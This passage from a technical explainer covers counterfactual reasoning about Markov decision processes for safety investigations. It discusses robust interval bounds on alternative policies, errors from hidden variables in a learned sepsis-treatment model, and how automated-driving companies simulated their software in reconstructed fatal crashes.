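**The two pairs share a possible next state.** The same limits would apply here if the investigator assumed nothing further, and Ang Li and Judea Pearl found them independently. These limits are often too wide to use, and they widen further over a trajectory. If a policy's probability of staying safe is between 0.8 and 1 at each of five steps, its probability of staying safe throughout is between 0.33 and 1.

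For this case, Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they call *counterfactual monotonicity*, has two parts. The recorded next state must be at least as likely in the counterfactual as it would be without the record. And a state that the system could have reached at the recorded step, but did not, must be at most as likely. With r for the recorded next state, the limits become:

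| Next state s′ | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| r, the recorded one | min(1, q(r)/p) | the larger of q(r) and 1 minus the other upper limits |
| ruled out by stability | 0 | 0 |
| possible at the recorded step, but not reached | q(s′) | the larger of 0 and 1 minus the other upper limits |
| impossible at the recorded step | the smaller of q(s′)/p and 1 − q(r) | the larger of 0 and 1 minus the other upper limits |

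In the cart example, the cart braked late and stopped in the forbidden bay 2. Early braking leads to bay 2 as often as late braking does, so the probability that the cart would still have stopped there can be as high as 1. Stability rules out bay 3, and bay 4 can have at most its ordinary probability of 0.5, so bay 2 must have at least 0.5. Early braking would therefore have avoided the violation with a probability between 0 and 0.5, instead of the earlier 0 to 1.

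The full and conference versions of *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* differ on when the outcome could have changed from the recorded state to another. Both rule out the change if the other state's probability was multiplied by a smaller factor than the recorded state's, but only the full version also rules it out if the factors are equal. So when an alternative state-action pair has exactly the same transition probabilities as the recorded pair, only the full version makes the recorded outcome certain.

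### Three states, three answers

To show why a further assumption is needed, Lally and colleagues use the three-state system in which the Gumbel-max model favoured one unreached state over another. The recorded move was from state 0 to state 1, which had a probability of 0.4, against 0.3 for each of the other two states. They ask where the system would have gone from state 1 under the same noise.

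| Next state from state 1 | Ordinary probability | Any compatible model | Gumbel-max model | With both assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

The race between countdowns gives the same figures as Gumbel-max. As before, the countdowns for states 0 and 2 both started above 0.3τ. From state 1 they run at speeds 0.4 and 0.6, so state 0's countdown can't finish before 0.75τ and state 2's can't finish before 0.5τ. State 0 can finish first only if state 2's countdown is still running at 0.75τ, which has probability exp(−0.15τ), or 1/1.15 averaged over τ. If it is still running, state 0 finishes first with probability 0.4, so its overall probability of finishing first is 0.4/1.15 = 0.348.

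Stability doesn't narrow the answer in this example. The recorded next state, state 1, is unreachable from state 1, so its probability fell to zero and the outcome may change to either of the others. Counterfactual monotonicity alone determines their probabilities. It caps state 0 at 0.4 and state 2 at 0.6, and since the two must add up to 1, both are at their caps. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.65, which violates the condition. An investigator who adopts both assumptions therefore excludes the Gumbel-max model, and its answer can lie outside her limits.

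### Is counterfactual monotonicity plausible?

Counterfactual monotonicity is easily confused with binary monotonicity, which compares two actions in the same circumstances. Counterfactual monotonicity compares a probability before and after reading the log. With two outcomes, it means that reading the log never lowers the probability of the recorded outcome in the alternative run. In the earlier example with violation probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, binary monotonicity fixed the probability of avoidance at 1/3, while counterfactual monotonicity allows anything from 1/3 to 0.8, the figure from re-simulation.

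It also differs from the condition that a better treatment never gives an individual a worse result. For Haugh and Singal's untreated patient, whose outcome was "better", the formulas still allow up to a 20 per cent chance that treatment would have led to "bad".

Lally and colleagues present counterfactual monotonicity as the intuition that the record should not raise the probability of an outcome that was possible but didn't happen. Their own example gives a reason to doubt it. If the three states are positions on a line, a move from 0 to 1 suggests a push to the right, and the same push would take the system from 1 to 2. The transition probabilities allow the second move to be certain given the first, because the push occurs in 0.4 of all circumstances and the move from 1 to 2 occurs in 0.6. Counterfactual monotonicity still caps the probability of the second move at 0.6, because it compares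 destinations, not directions.

The light example raises a stronger objection. Suppose a press always flips the light, and a power surge also flips it at one step in ten. If both happen at once, they cancel out. This mechanism reproduces all the probabilities in the light's MDP and corresponds to b = 0.1 in the table of four combinations. In the two-press record, the light stayed on after the first press, so there must have been a surge. Without the press, the surge would have turned the light off, so the alternative policy, which presses only when the light is off, would have failed at the first step. With both assumptions, the formulas instead give a probability between 0.89 and 0.90 that this policy would have kept the light on for both steps.

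Lally and colleagues allow for such cases by also giving formulas that assume stability alone or neither assumption, so someone who knows the system can drop whatever doesn't fit. In their test systems, the choice made little difference on average. Dropping both assumptions raised the mean width of the limits from 0.082 to 0.100 in a fairly predictable grid world, from 0.552 to 0.646 in a more random one, and from 0.138 to 0.140 in a simulation of sepsis treatment. They conclude that the assumptions don't exclude too many models. But an average over all transitions can hide large differences in the few that decide a particular case. For the light's first step, the assumptions narrow the range from between 0 and 1 to exactly 1.

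### From limits on transitions to limits on a policy

The *interval counterfactual MDP* replaces each transition probability in the counterfactual MDP with a lower and an upper limit. To evaluate an alternative policy, the investigator works backwards from the end of the record. She gives each final state the value 1 if the run has met the requirement and 0 if it has not. The value of each earlier state is the average value of the possible next states, weighted by the least favourable probabilities that the limits allow. The value of the initial state is the lowest possible probability that the policy would have avoided the violation. Repeating the calculation with the most favourable probabilities gives the highest.

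For known transition probabilities, Lally and colleagues prove that every choice within the limits corresponds to a valid counterfactual MDP, so the limits on the result are not wider than they need to be. This does, however, treat each recorded step separately. In the two-press record of the light, the transition probabilities alone give limits of 0 and 1 for the alternative policy. The upper limit requires b = 0 at the first step and b = 0.1 at the second. If the same mechanism operates at both steps, b has one value and the policy succeeds with probability

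(0.1 − b)/0.1 × (0.8 + b)/0.9,

which is at most 8/9. An investigator who is sure that the mechanism didn't change during the run can therefore sometimes narrow the range further.

The same backward calculation can also search for a policy. At each state, it compares the actions by their least favourable value and keeps the best:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of min over P of { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) Vₜ₊₁(s′) }

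Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P ranges over all probabilities within the limits. The resulting *robust counterfactual policy* has the best worst-case performance. If the true causal model satisfies the assumptions, the policy does at least as well as the calculated worst case.

Another example from the paper shows how the record can change the choice of action. In state 0, action a₀ leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and action a₁ with probabilities 0.08, 0.1 and 0.82. The states carry rewards of 0, 2 and 1, so a₀ is normally better, with an average reward of 1.4 against 1.02. On the recorded run, a₀ led to state 0, and repeating it under the same noise would certainly do so again. For a₁, stability rules out state 1, and the formulas give state 2 a probability between 0.2 and 0.82. The robust policy therefore switches to a₁, because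 its average reward is 0.2 even in the worst case, compared with 0 for a₀.

### How robust policies compared with Gumbel-max policies

Lally and colleagues compared their robust policy with the policy that is best according to the Gumbel-max model. They used the two grid worlds, another navigation task (Frozen Lake), the sepsis simulation and an aircraft control task. For each task, they generated 100 records with a policy that acted at random, then calculated the lowest expected total reward that each of the two compared policies could receive within the limits.

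| Task | Robust policy, worst case | Gumbel-max policy, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, more predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, more random | −81 | −230 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy can't score lower in this comparison because it maximises the quantity in the table. Only the size of the gap is informative. It was modest in the predictable grid world, where the limits are narrow, and large for sepsis. A policy that looks best under the Gumbel-max model can therefore do much worse under another model that fits the same data.

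The robust policy's advantage was smaller after a catastrophe, when an accident investigator would need it most. In a separate test, Lally and colleagues chose one record that ended in catastrophe, one that narrowly avoided it and one that was slightly inefficient. They sampled 200 counterfactual MDPs within the limits and 10,000 paths from each. In the more random grid world, the lowest total reward on any path after the near miss was 14 for the robust policy and −598 for the Gumbel-max policy. After the catastrophe, it was −698 for both.

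A robust policy tends to stay on the recorded path, because the outcome there is certain. This keeps the system safe if the record is a near miss, but if the path ended in a violation, staying on it repeats the violation, so any useful policy has to leave it and accept an uncertain outcome. In the sepsis simulation, for the catastrophic record, the robust policy had a better worst path than the Gumbel-max policy (−7,150 against −9,050), but the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, and neither reliably improved on what had actually happened.

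The formulas also make the interval counterfactual MDP faster to build than the Gumbel-max version, which has to estimate its probabilities by sampling. Building it took 0.3 seconds instead of 55 for the more random grid world, and 688 seconds instead of 2,940 for sepsis.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

So far the transition probabilities have been known exactly. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, the same three researchers instead count how often each transition occurred in a finite set of recorded trajectories. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard, cautious way to turn a count into an interval for the true probability. To be 90 per cent confident that all the intervals contain the true probabilities, they divide the permitted 10 per cent error evenly among the transitions. With 50 uncertain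 transitions, each interval needs 99.8 per cent confidence. They assume that the investigator knows which transitions are possible.

The counterfactual limits then have to hold for every MDP within these intervals and every causal model that fits it. In the earlier example with no shared next states, p was 0.8, q(s′) was 0.9 and the lower limit was 0.875. If the data only place p between 0.75 and 0.85 and q(s′) between 0.85 and 0.95, the lower limit comes from the lowest value of each:

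(0.75 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.8.

The formulas for the other cases are longer because the extreme values must belong to a single MDP whose probabilities add up to 1. The upper limits are always exact, but some lower limits are lower than necessary when the pairs share possible next states. The researchers also give a slower calculation that makes these exact, but it changed at most 4.4 per cent of transitions in any test system, so they recommend the quick version.

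If the estimated intervals contain the true MDP with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the limits provably contain the true counterfactual MDP with at least the same probability. The 90 per cent covers only uncertainty from the data, not the possibility that counterfactual stability or monotonicity is false. The analysis assigns no probabilities to the remaining causal models and considers only the worst case among them.

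One experiment shows how much of the uncertainty more data could remove. In the more predictable grid world, the true average reward of an improved policy was 333. The table shows the limits on its counterfactual reward, averaged over 100 records.

| Transition probabilities | Lower limit | Upper limit | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| Estimated from 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
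| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The last 138 points come from the unknown causal mechanism, and more paths would not remove them. An investigator with only 10,000 paths could remove up to 77 points by collecting more.

Policies computed from 100,000 paths lost little value compared with policies computed from the exact probabilities. In the more random grid world, their worst-case value was −21.9 instead of −21.1, while the Gumbel-max policy computed from the same data scored −56.6. But few accident investigators will have 100,000 recorded runs of the system, and the loss was already larger in the sepsis and aircraft tasks, which have more states.

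### The fewest actions that had to change

The same paper also describes a way to investigate which recorded actions were responsible for a bad outcome. It defines a *minimal robust counterfactual intervention* as the policy that changes the fewest recorded actions and still guarantees a chosen average reward under every model within the limits. The search adds a counter of the remaining changes to the state, then repeats the backward calculation with no changes allowed, then one, then two, until the worst case reaches the target. For a safety requirement, the reward can be 1 for a safe run and 0 for a violation, so the target is a probability of avoiding the violation.

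In one recorded grid-world run, the agent ended up in a fire. With one change allowed, the policy changed the second action and moved the agent back towards the start. Most counterfactual paths then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. With two changes allowed, the policy changed the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60 per cent of paths reached the goal. How many actions to change, and which ones, depends on the target outcome, so an investigator who calls an action responsible should also say for which outcome.

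The researchers relate their definition to *actual causes*, which are minimal sets of actions whose change would have changed the outcome. Finding an actual cause requires the true causal model and the exact noise. Both are uncertain here, so the change has to work on average in every remaining model. The number of changes therefore reflects uncertainty as well as responsibility for the outcome. If one change would actually have been enough but the data can't rule out a model in which it fails, the method may require two. The Gumbel-max model tended to err in the other direction, often giving fewer changes than the exact limits required.

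### From an interval to a verdict

To reach a verdict, the investigator first decides how probable the avoidance must be. She then compares this figure with the limits for the alternative policy:

- **Avoided:** the lower limit is at least the required probability.
- **Not avoided:** the upper limit is below it.
- **Undetermined:** the required probability lies between the limits, or equals the upper one.

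"Not avoided" here means that the policy would not have been reliable enough under any compatible model. It may still have had some chance of success.

The following table shows the verdicts for the examples in this section when the required probability is 0.75. In the last row, the violation is staying in state 0.

| Record and alternative | Transition probabilities alone | With stability and counterfactual monotonicity |
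|---|---|---|
| Light: one press turned it off; do nothing instead | 0.89 to 1, avoided | 0.89 to 0.90, avoided |
| Light: two presses, the second turned it off; press only when off | 0 to 1, undetermined | 0.89 to 0.90, avoided |
| Cart: late braking ended in bay 2; brake early | 0 to 1, undetermined | 0 to 0.5, not avoided |
| Three states: a₀ stayed in state 0; choose a₁ | 0.2 to 1, undetermined | 0.2 to 0.82, undetermined |

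The Gumbel-max model would give a single probability in every row. In the last row it is 0.38, which would suggest "not avoided", although other models that satisfy both assumptions give a probability above 0.75.

Only the first verdict holds regardless of the mechanism. In the second and third rows, the verdict depends on the assumptions, so the investigator has to defend them for the system in question. She can use the limits to work out what to look for. For example, the verdict on the two presses depends on b, the share of circumstances in which the light would go off by itself but stay on if someone pressed the switch. She can't learn b from more logs of single runs, but an electrician who opens the switch may be able to tell whether a surge and a press can cancel each other out.

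## What goes wrong when the model of the system is learned or incomplete?

The limits in the previous section allow for different causal mechanisms, but they are valid only if the model contains the right states. If the investigator leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, she calculates limits for the wrong system. Oberst and Sontag show this problem in a simulated hospital, where they knew what the model lacked and could check how the alternative policy actually performed.

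### A learned treatment policy for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose). At each step the physician can give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors (which raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies if at least three vital signs are outside the normal range at once, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. The reward is 1 for a discharge, −1 for a death and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps.

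Oberst and Sontag calculated the observed policy with full knowledge of the simulator, but made it take a different action at random 5 per cent of the time. They recorded 1,000 patients under this policy, then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They estimated an MDP from the remaining data by counting transitions, and used the best policy for that MDP as the alternative policy.

They first evaluated the alternative policy by *importance sampling*, which needs no model of the patient. It gives more weight to recorded runs whose actions the alternative policy would also have been likely to take. They also re-simulated the policy in the learned MDP and used the Gumbel-max model to calculate five counterfactual paths per patient. The alternative policy scored higher than the observed one under all three methods, but it performed worse in the real simulator.

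To see how much this depended on the particular patients, they repeated the experiment 100 times, both with the two variables hidden and with everything visible. The table gives the average rewards.

| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Observed policy, actual reward | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Alternative, importance sampling on the same patients | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Alternative, importance sampling on 1,000 new patients | 0.32 | −0.04 |
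| Alternative, re-simulation in the learned MDP | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Alternative, actual reward | −0.27 | −0.19 |

In the original experiment, the counterfactual estimate was about as optimistic as re-simulation. Their agreement doesn't confirm either estimate, because both use the same learned MDP and, by Buesing and colleagues' result, their averages must coincide. The alternative policy did badly even with nothing hidden, so the hidden variables are only part of the problem. The full model has 1,440 states instead of 144, and 1,000 patients are too few to estimate it well. Oberst and Sontag could not say how much each factor contributed.

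### How the paired paths exposed the fault

The counterfactual paths were more useful for examining individual patients. Oberst and Sontag sorted the patients into nine groups by what happened to them (death, discharge or neither) and by the most common outcome of their five counterfactual paths. About 10 per cent of all patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the alternative policy. A physician can review these patients' charts for the reason.

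In one such case, the five alternative paths match the record until step 2, when the two policies first choose differently. All five then end in discharge because the alternative policy stops treatment. But the chart contains the glucose readings that the model never received, and they were dangerously low at steps 5, 7, 8 and 11. The simulator does not discharge patients whose glucose is that low.

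The learned MDP could not represent glucose problems. These are fairly rare, so in the records a patient with three normal vital signs usually went home once treatment stopped. In the model, stopping treatment in that state led to discharge, so the policy stopped treatment there.

The conclusion that this patient would have lived was therefore unfounded, but it led to the fault in the model. This supports using such conclusions to choose which charts to read, but not reporting them as findings. The demonstration is also limited because Oberst and Sontag had hidden the glucose themselves, so they knew where to look. They did not test whether physicians would have found the error unaided.

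### Hidden common causes

A simpler, hypothetical ward shows why the error was so large in the cases that mattered. All its patients have normal readings for the three visible vital signs, and 90 per cent also have normal glucose. The doctors see the glucose reading, and they stop treatment if it is normal and continue if it is low. Patients with normal glucose go home when treatment stops, but patients with low glucose would not if theirs were stopped.

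In a log that omits glucose, discharge follows every decision to stop treatment, so the learned probability of discharge after stopping is 1. But if a policy stopped treatment for everyone, 90 per cent of patients would be discharged.

Glucose is a hidden common cause here because it influences both the action and the outcome. Writing h for the hidden variable, the log gives

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(h | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, h),

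while the effect of assigning the action is

Σ P(h | s) P(s′ | s, a, h),

with both sums over the values of h. They can differ when whoever chose the action knew something about h that is missing from the log. In the ward, P(normal glucose | stop) is 1 and P(normal glucose) is 0.9.

The model's error is ten percentage points overall, but it is 100 points in every run where the always-stop policy and the doctors disagree, and those are the runs an investigator examines when she compares policies case by case. The two differ only for patients whose treatment the doctors continued, all of whom have low glucose. The model predicts that these patients would certainly be discharged under the always-stop policy, when the true probability is zero.

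If a program controlled the system, she can rule out this problem by logging everything the program reads. The observed policy in the sepsis study was also a program, but it read the two variables that Oberst and Sontag then deleted. The problem is harder to rule out when a person was in control, because nobody can log everything a nurse notices or a driver feels through the steering wheel. The limits from the previous section do not help either, because they assume no hidden common cause exists.

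### States that the log shows only in part

A hidden variable can also mislead an investigator when it doesn't influence the choice of action. Buesing and colleagues treat the hidden initial state as part of the noise, so abduction has to infer it from the whole history of observations. According to Oberst and Sontag, transitions in the grid world Buesing and colleagues used were deterministic, so there was no transition noise to infer, as there would be with patients.

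Suppose the log contains glucose but not diabetes. At each step, glucose is out of range with probability 0.4 in a diabetic and 0.1 in anyone else, whatever the treatment. A patient has two abnormal readings in a row. One patient in five is diabetic, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this one is diabetic rises from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.4²) / (0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1²) = 0.8.

This affects all the other steps of the alternative run. The probability that glucose stays in range for the next three steps is 0.8 × 0.6³ + 0.2 × 0.9³, or about 0.32. Ignoring the two readings and using the average probability at each step would give 0.84³, or about 0.59.

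The counterfactual MDP described earlier can't make this connection, because it infers the noise at each step from that step alone. To use it correctly, the investigator has to add diabetes to the state and treat its value as unknown. For each sampled run, she draws that value once, based on the whole record, and keeps it fixed throughout the run.

### Transitions that nobody has seen

Three on-or-off treatments give eight actions, so with 1,440 states there are 11,520 state-action pairs. The 1,000 patients supplied at most 20,000 transitions, and these were concentrated on a few pairs because the observed policy nearly always took the same action in the same state.

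Oberst and Sontag assumed that the patient would die after any state-action combination that never occurred, and they confirmed that the learned policy never chose one. This is a sensible precaution when designing a policy. In an investigation, it would imply that every untried repair would fail, so a finding of "not avoided" would only restate the assumption.

Combinations that occurred only once or twice cause the opposite error. Suppose that in some state five unusual treatments each kill half the patients who receive them, and the log contains two patients for each. The probability that both patients survive a given treatment is 1/4, so the probability that at least one treatment shows no deaths is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 0.76. A learning algorithm will choose that treatment, because the model rates it as perfectly safe. So a policy tends to score too well in the model used to compute it. This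 may partly explain why re-simulation overrated the policy in the sepsis study even when nothing was hidden.

### Learned world models

When a system observes its surroundings through cameras, engineers can't list its states and count the transitions between them. They may instead train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), defines it as a network that summarises the history of observations and actions in a *latent state*, a set of numbers, and uses this to predict the next latent state, observation and reward.

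Abduction requires separating the controller's contribution from the circumstances. Training improves the network's predictions but does not force it to keep the two apart. In the first step of the robot's recorded run, the controller commanded [0, 1], the disturbance added [0.1, −0.5], and the robot moved by [0.1, 0.5]. A network could store only the total displacement, as a single feature, and still reproduce the record perfectly.

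The investigator changes the first action to [0, 0.5] and keeps the latent feature fixed, as she would keep the noise. The robot still lands at [0.1, 0.5], and if the other two steps are as recorded, it ends at [1.3, 2.1], inside the forbidden region. With the disturbance separated correctly, it would have ended safely at [1.3, 1.6]. The results differ because she has treated part of the old policy's behaviour as wind. If she draws a new latent state instead, she loses the record's information about the wind and is only re-simulating.

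Researchers in this field also use "counterfactual" more loosely. Zidan and colleagues describe driving systems that simulate counterfactual futures before choosing a path. No outcome has occurred at that point, so there is nothing to condition on. Even this easier task is hard. *XMind* (2026) points to recent work on the difficulty of estimating futures in which the vehicle itself acts differently. Driving logs provide little data for these estimates because careful drivers do much the same thing in the same situation. For example, logs with thousands of cars braking for pedestrians contain hardly any examples of cars that didn't brake.

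### Putting another driver into a real crash

Crash investigators face several of these problems at once. Their record is incomplete, and they must model the people in the other vehicles as part of the system. Companies that build automated vehicles nevertheless publish conclusions about whether their software would have avoided particular crashes.

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) is an early and unusually detailed example, written by employees of Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service. They began with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded crashes with missing files, unsuitable vehicles, roads without a usable map or speed limits above 45 miles per hour, which left 72 crashes with 91 vehicles that Waymo's software could replace. An outside engineering firm reconstructed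 the movements before each crash, mostly from police material, without knowing who would use the results or why. The researchers then replaced one vehicle at a time with Waymo's software.

They distinguished the *initiator*, who made the first unexpected move, from the *responder*, who had to react to it.

| Vehicle replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
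| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The responder results are more informative than the perfect score for initiators, whose errors included running red lights, turning across traffic and drifting out of the lane. Any driver who obeys the rules and stays in control avoids most of those errors. As responder, the software avoided 32 collisions, 20 of them without an emergency manoeuvre, typically because it had slowed down early. In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light.

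Scanlon and colleagues departed from a strict counterfactual in one respect, by timing the software's start so that the two vehicles would still meet if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the original driver was speeding, software that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the other car. This is a fair test of driving skill, because the software gets no credit for lucky timing. But it does not show whether the crash would have happened if the software had set off in the human driver's place.

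The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had. It leaves out any trip that a human completed safely but on which the software would have crashed. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that automated vehicles may fail in ways of their own, so the 32 of 39 can't be read as a reduction in the total number of crashes.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compared the software with a better driver than the ones who had crashed. This driver was a simulated human who was unimpaired and always watching the conflict. The study used the 16 cases in which the software had needed an emergency manoeuvre, and started the simulated human at the software's speed and position. The software avoided 12 of the collisions and the simulated human avoided 10. Estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93 per cent with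 the software and 84 per cent with the human. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, but the comparison is closer to what a court would want to know, which is whether an attentive person could have avoided the crash. Scanlon and colleagues republished the study in 2026 through SAE International, an engineering society.

Other companies have made similar claims with less detail. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, examined fatal truck crashes between Dallas and Houston. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) reports that Aurora's software would have prevented all 29 crashes in which it could have replaced the initiating vehicle. For 14 fatal crashes on a Californian motorway, *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (Aurora, 2024) claims only that the software "would not have caused" any of them, which is weaker than claiming it would have avoided them. It includes a disclaimer that details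 may differ between the original crash and the simulation. In one case Aurora deliberately made the scene harder, which is useful for testing software but changes circumstances that a counterfactual must hold fixed. Neither account explains how the other road users react.

### The other drivers have policies too

In the 2021 Waymo study, the other driver does not react. He keeps moving as he was before any attempt to avoid the crash, even if he braked or swerved in reality. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) also makes the other vehicle follow a predetermined path in its crash-based tests.

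A small calculation shows the effect this assumption can have. Two cars travel at 20 metres per second, the second 30 metres behind the first. In the record, the first car does not brake and hits a pedestrian. Under the alternative policy, it brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops after 25 metres, before reaching the pedestrian. When the first car starts braking, the second driver is 55 metres from the point where it will stop.

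| Driver behind | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| follows his recorded path | does not stop | collision at 20 m/s |
| brakes equally hard after 1 second | 45 m | stops 10 m short |
| brakes equally hard after 2 seconds | 65 m | collision at about 13 m/s |

If the safety requirement is that nobody collides, the verdict depends on whether the driver would have reacted within 1.5 seconds. We can't tell from the log, because the car in front never braked.

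The other driver also chooses his actions by a policy, so they may change in the alternative run. The noise in his behavior, such as how attentive he was at that moment, should stay the same. An investigator who replays his recorded path repeats the mistake of inserting actions chosen in the recorded states, this time for the other driver. If he braked in the real crash, she can estimate his reaction time from the record and use it in the alternative run.

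Scanlon and colleagues describe assuming an unresponsive driver as generally conservative, because people often try to avoid an imminent crash. This is plausible for the two vehicles in a collision, and in the table the driver who does not react does worst. The assumption is not conservative when a reaction creates a new danger. Suppose the software slows down early and leaves a gap, and a driver who had been waiting at the roadside pulls into it. A replay would keep him waiting, so the run would appear safe. Waymo's reconstructions also left out most of the surrounding traffic, so there was often no car behind that could hit a braking one.

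Switching policies late can limit the problem. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts the simulation so close to the failure that the vehicle has only its minimum reaction time left. Other drivers then have little time to respond differently, but the alternative policy also has no time to slow down early, which is how Waymo's software avoided most of its responder collisions.

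The alternative is to model the reactions, but the choice of model can affect the result. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) cites earlier work in which the driver model had a large effect on the estimated benefit of driver assistance. As an extreme example, *CounterScene* (2026) takes recorded scenes that ended safely and causes a collision by removing the safety margin of one other vehicle, such as one that had yielded.

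Newer simulators learn these reactions from data. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), the simulated drivers mostly brake, with reaction times similar to those of people in real crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) reported 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres in its model of a roundabout, compared with 1.21 at the real one. Such agreement is much better than a guess, but it is agreement between averages, so it doesn't show how the particular driver behind the car that day would have reacted.

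Waymo has also used simulated outcomes in its own safety record. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how, when a test driver takes over from the software, the company simulates the next few seconds as if she had not. Of the 47 contacts Waymo counted over 6.1 million miles in 2019, 29 happened only in simulation. The method keeps everyone's real behaviour up to the takeover, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene, but after that it relies on models of human behaviour that were still being refined.

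### What an investigator can check

An analyst can first test the model's predictions on runs not used to build it, which reveals whether it has merely memorised its data. In the sepsis study with nothing hidden, importance sampling came much closer to the truth on new patients than on the original ones. But the results on new patients varied widely, with 95 per cent of them falling between −0.94 and 0.80, so one such test proves little.

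New data from the same operators also can't reveal a hidden common cause. In the simplified ward, the model predicts that everyone goes home after treatment stops, and new records from the same doctors will always match that prediction. She needs runs in which something other than the patient's condition determined the action, like the test drives with the cart. The 5 per cent of actions that were random in the sepsis study would work if the log marked them, because some of them stopped treatment regardless of glucose.

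Reproducing the record tests the reconstruction. At Waymo, a person compared each reconstruction with its replay in the simulator. The researchers ran every case five times because parts of the software are not deterministic, and they reported the worst result, though no case had a crash in some runs but not in others. Comparing a replay with the record finds misplaced vehicles and programming errors, but not a missing variable such as glucose.

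For crashes, an analyst can vary the uncertain details of the reconstruction. When Waymo's researchers were unsure when a traffic light had changed, they tried the possible times at half-second intervals and reported the most severe collision. They used a single reconstruction for speeds and positions, and they say that some collisions were avoided by small margins and might have happened.

Expert review can find a variable missing from the model if the expert has information the model lacked. The physician needs the glucose chart, and a crash investigator may need a witness or a photograph of the junction. By reading the charts of patients who the model predicts would have lived, the expert can find out why the model is too optimistic. She should also read some charts of patients who the model predicts would have died anyway, because a model that is too pessimistic would include avoidable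 deaths in that group.

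## How far along the alternative path does the record still count?

Even with a good model of the system, the investigator infers the noise from a single recorded path, and the alternative policy may leave that path early. The further it goes, the less the log helps her, for two reasons. With *loss of influence*, the alternative run reaches states where the inferred noise doesn't affect what happens next, so the calculation turns into re-simulation. With *error growth*, the noise still matters, but small errors in the noise, the state or the model's parameters multiply until the computed path is useless. Better measurements help only with the second problem, by slowing the growth of errors.

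### When the inferred noise stops mattering

Suppose a trolley runs along a rail with numbered positions. When it receives a command to move forward one position, it moves one with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2. At one step of the recorded run, it received this command at position 5 and moved to 7. Under the alternative policy, it would have received the same command at the same step, but perhaps at a different position.

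| Position in the alternative run | Possible next positions | Overshoot in the Gumbel-max model | Overshoot if the same push acts everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as recorded | 6 or 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 or 8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 3 or lower, 7 or higher | neither 6 nor 7 | 0.2 | 1 |

The Gumbel-max model has a separate noise variable for each destination, and the log contains information only about the noise for 6 and 7, the two positions the trolley could have reached. If the trolley starts from 6, a normal move takes it to 7, so the noise that favoured 7 in the log now makes another overshoot less likely. If it starts from 7, it can reach only 8 or 9. The log contains no information about the noise for either position, so an overshoot has its ordinary probability of 0.2.

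*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves this in general. If the alternative state and action share no possible next state with the recorded ones, the Gumbel-max model gives exactly the MDP's ordinary probabilities. The light never has this problem because it has only two states. In a system with thousands of states, the record can stop influencing an alternative run after a step or two.

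The Gumbel-max model returns to ordinary probabilities, but other causal models can give different results. For the last row of the table, the formulas in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* allow any probability from 0 to 1. In the robot's equation, the record never loses influence, because each recorded gust moves the robot by the same amount wherever it is. If an investigator believes something similar is true of the trolley, she can define the outcomes as "one forward" and "two forward" rather than as positions. The Gumbel-max model then predicts an overshoot from every position.

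### Keeping the alternative run close to the record

Kazemi and colleagues say the record has *one-step influence* on a state and action at a given step if that pair shares at least one possible next state with the recorded state and action at that step. The investigator can check this exactly from the transition table. Comparing the counterfactual and ordinary probabilities would be less reliable, because the Gumbel-max counterfactual probabilities are usually estimated from samples.

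A policy that has to meet this condition at every step may have almost no freedom to leave the recorded path. Kazemi and colleagues therefore relax it to *k-step influence*, which requires only that some path of k steps from the current state and action meets the condition at least once. When k or fewer steps of the record remain, they assume that the influence holds.

Their algorithm removes everything from the counterfactual MDP that violates this constraint:

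1. For each recorded state and action, list the possible next states.
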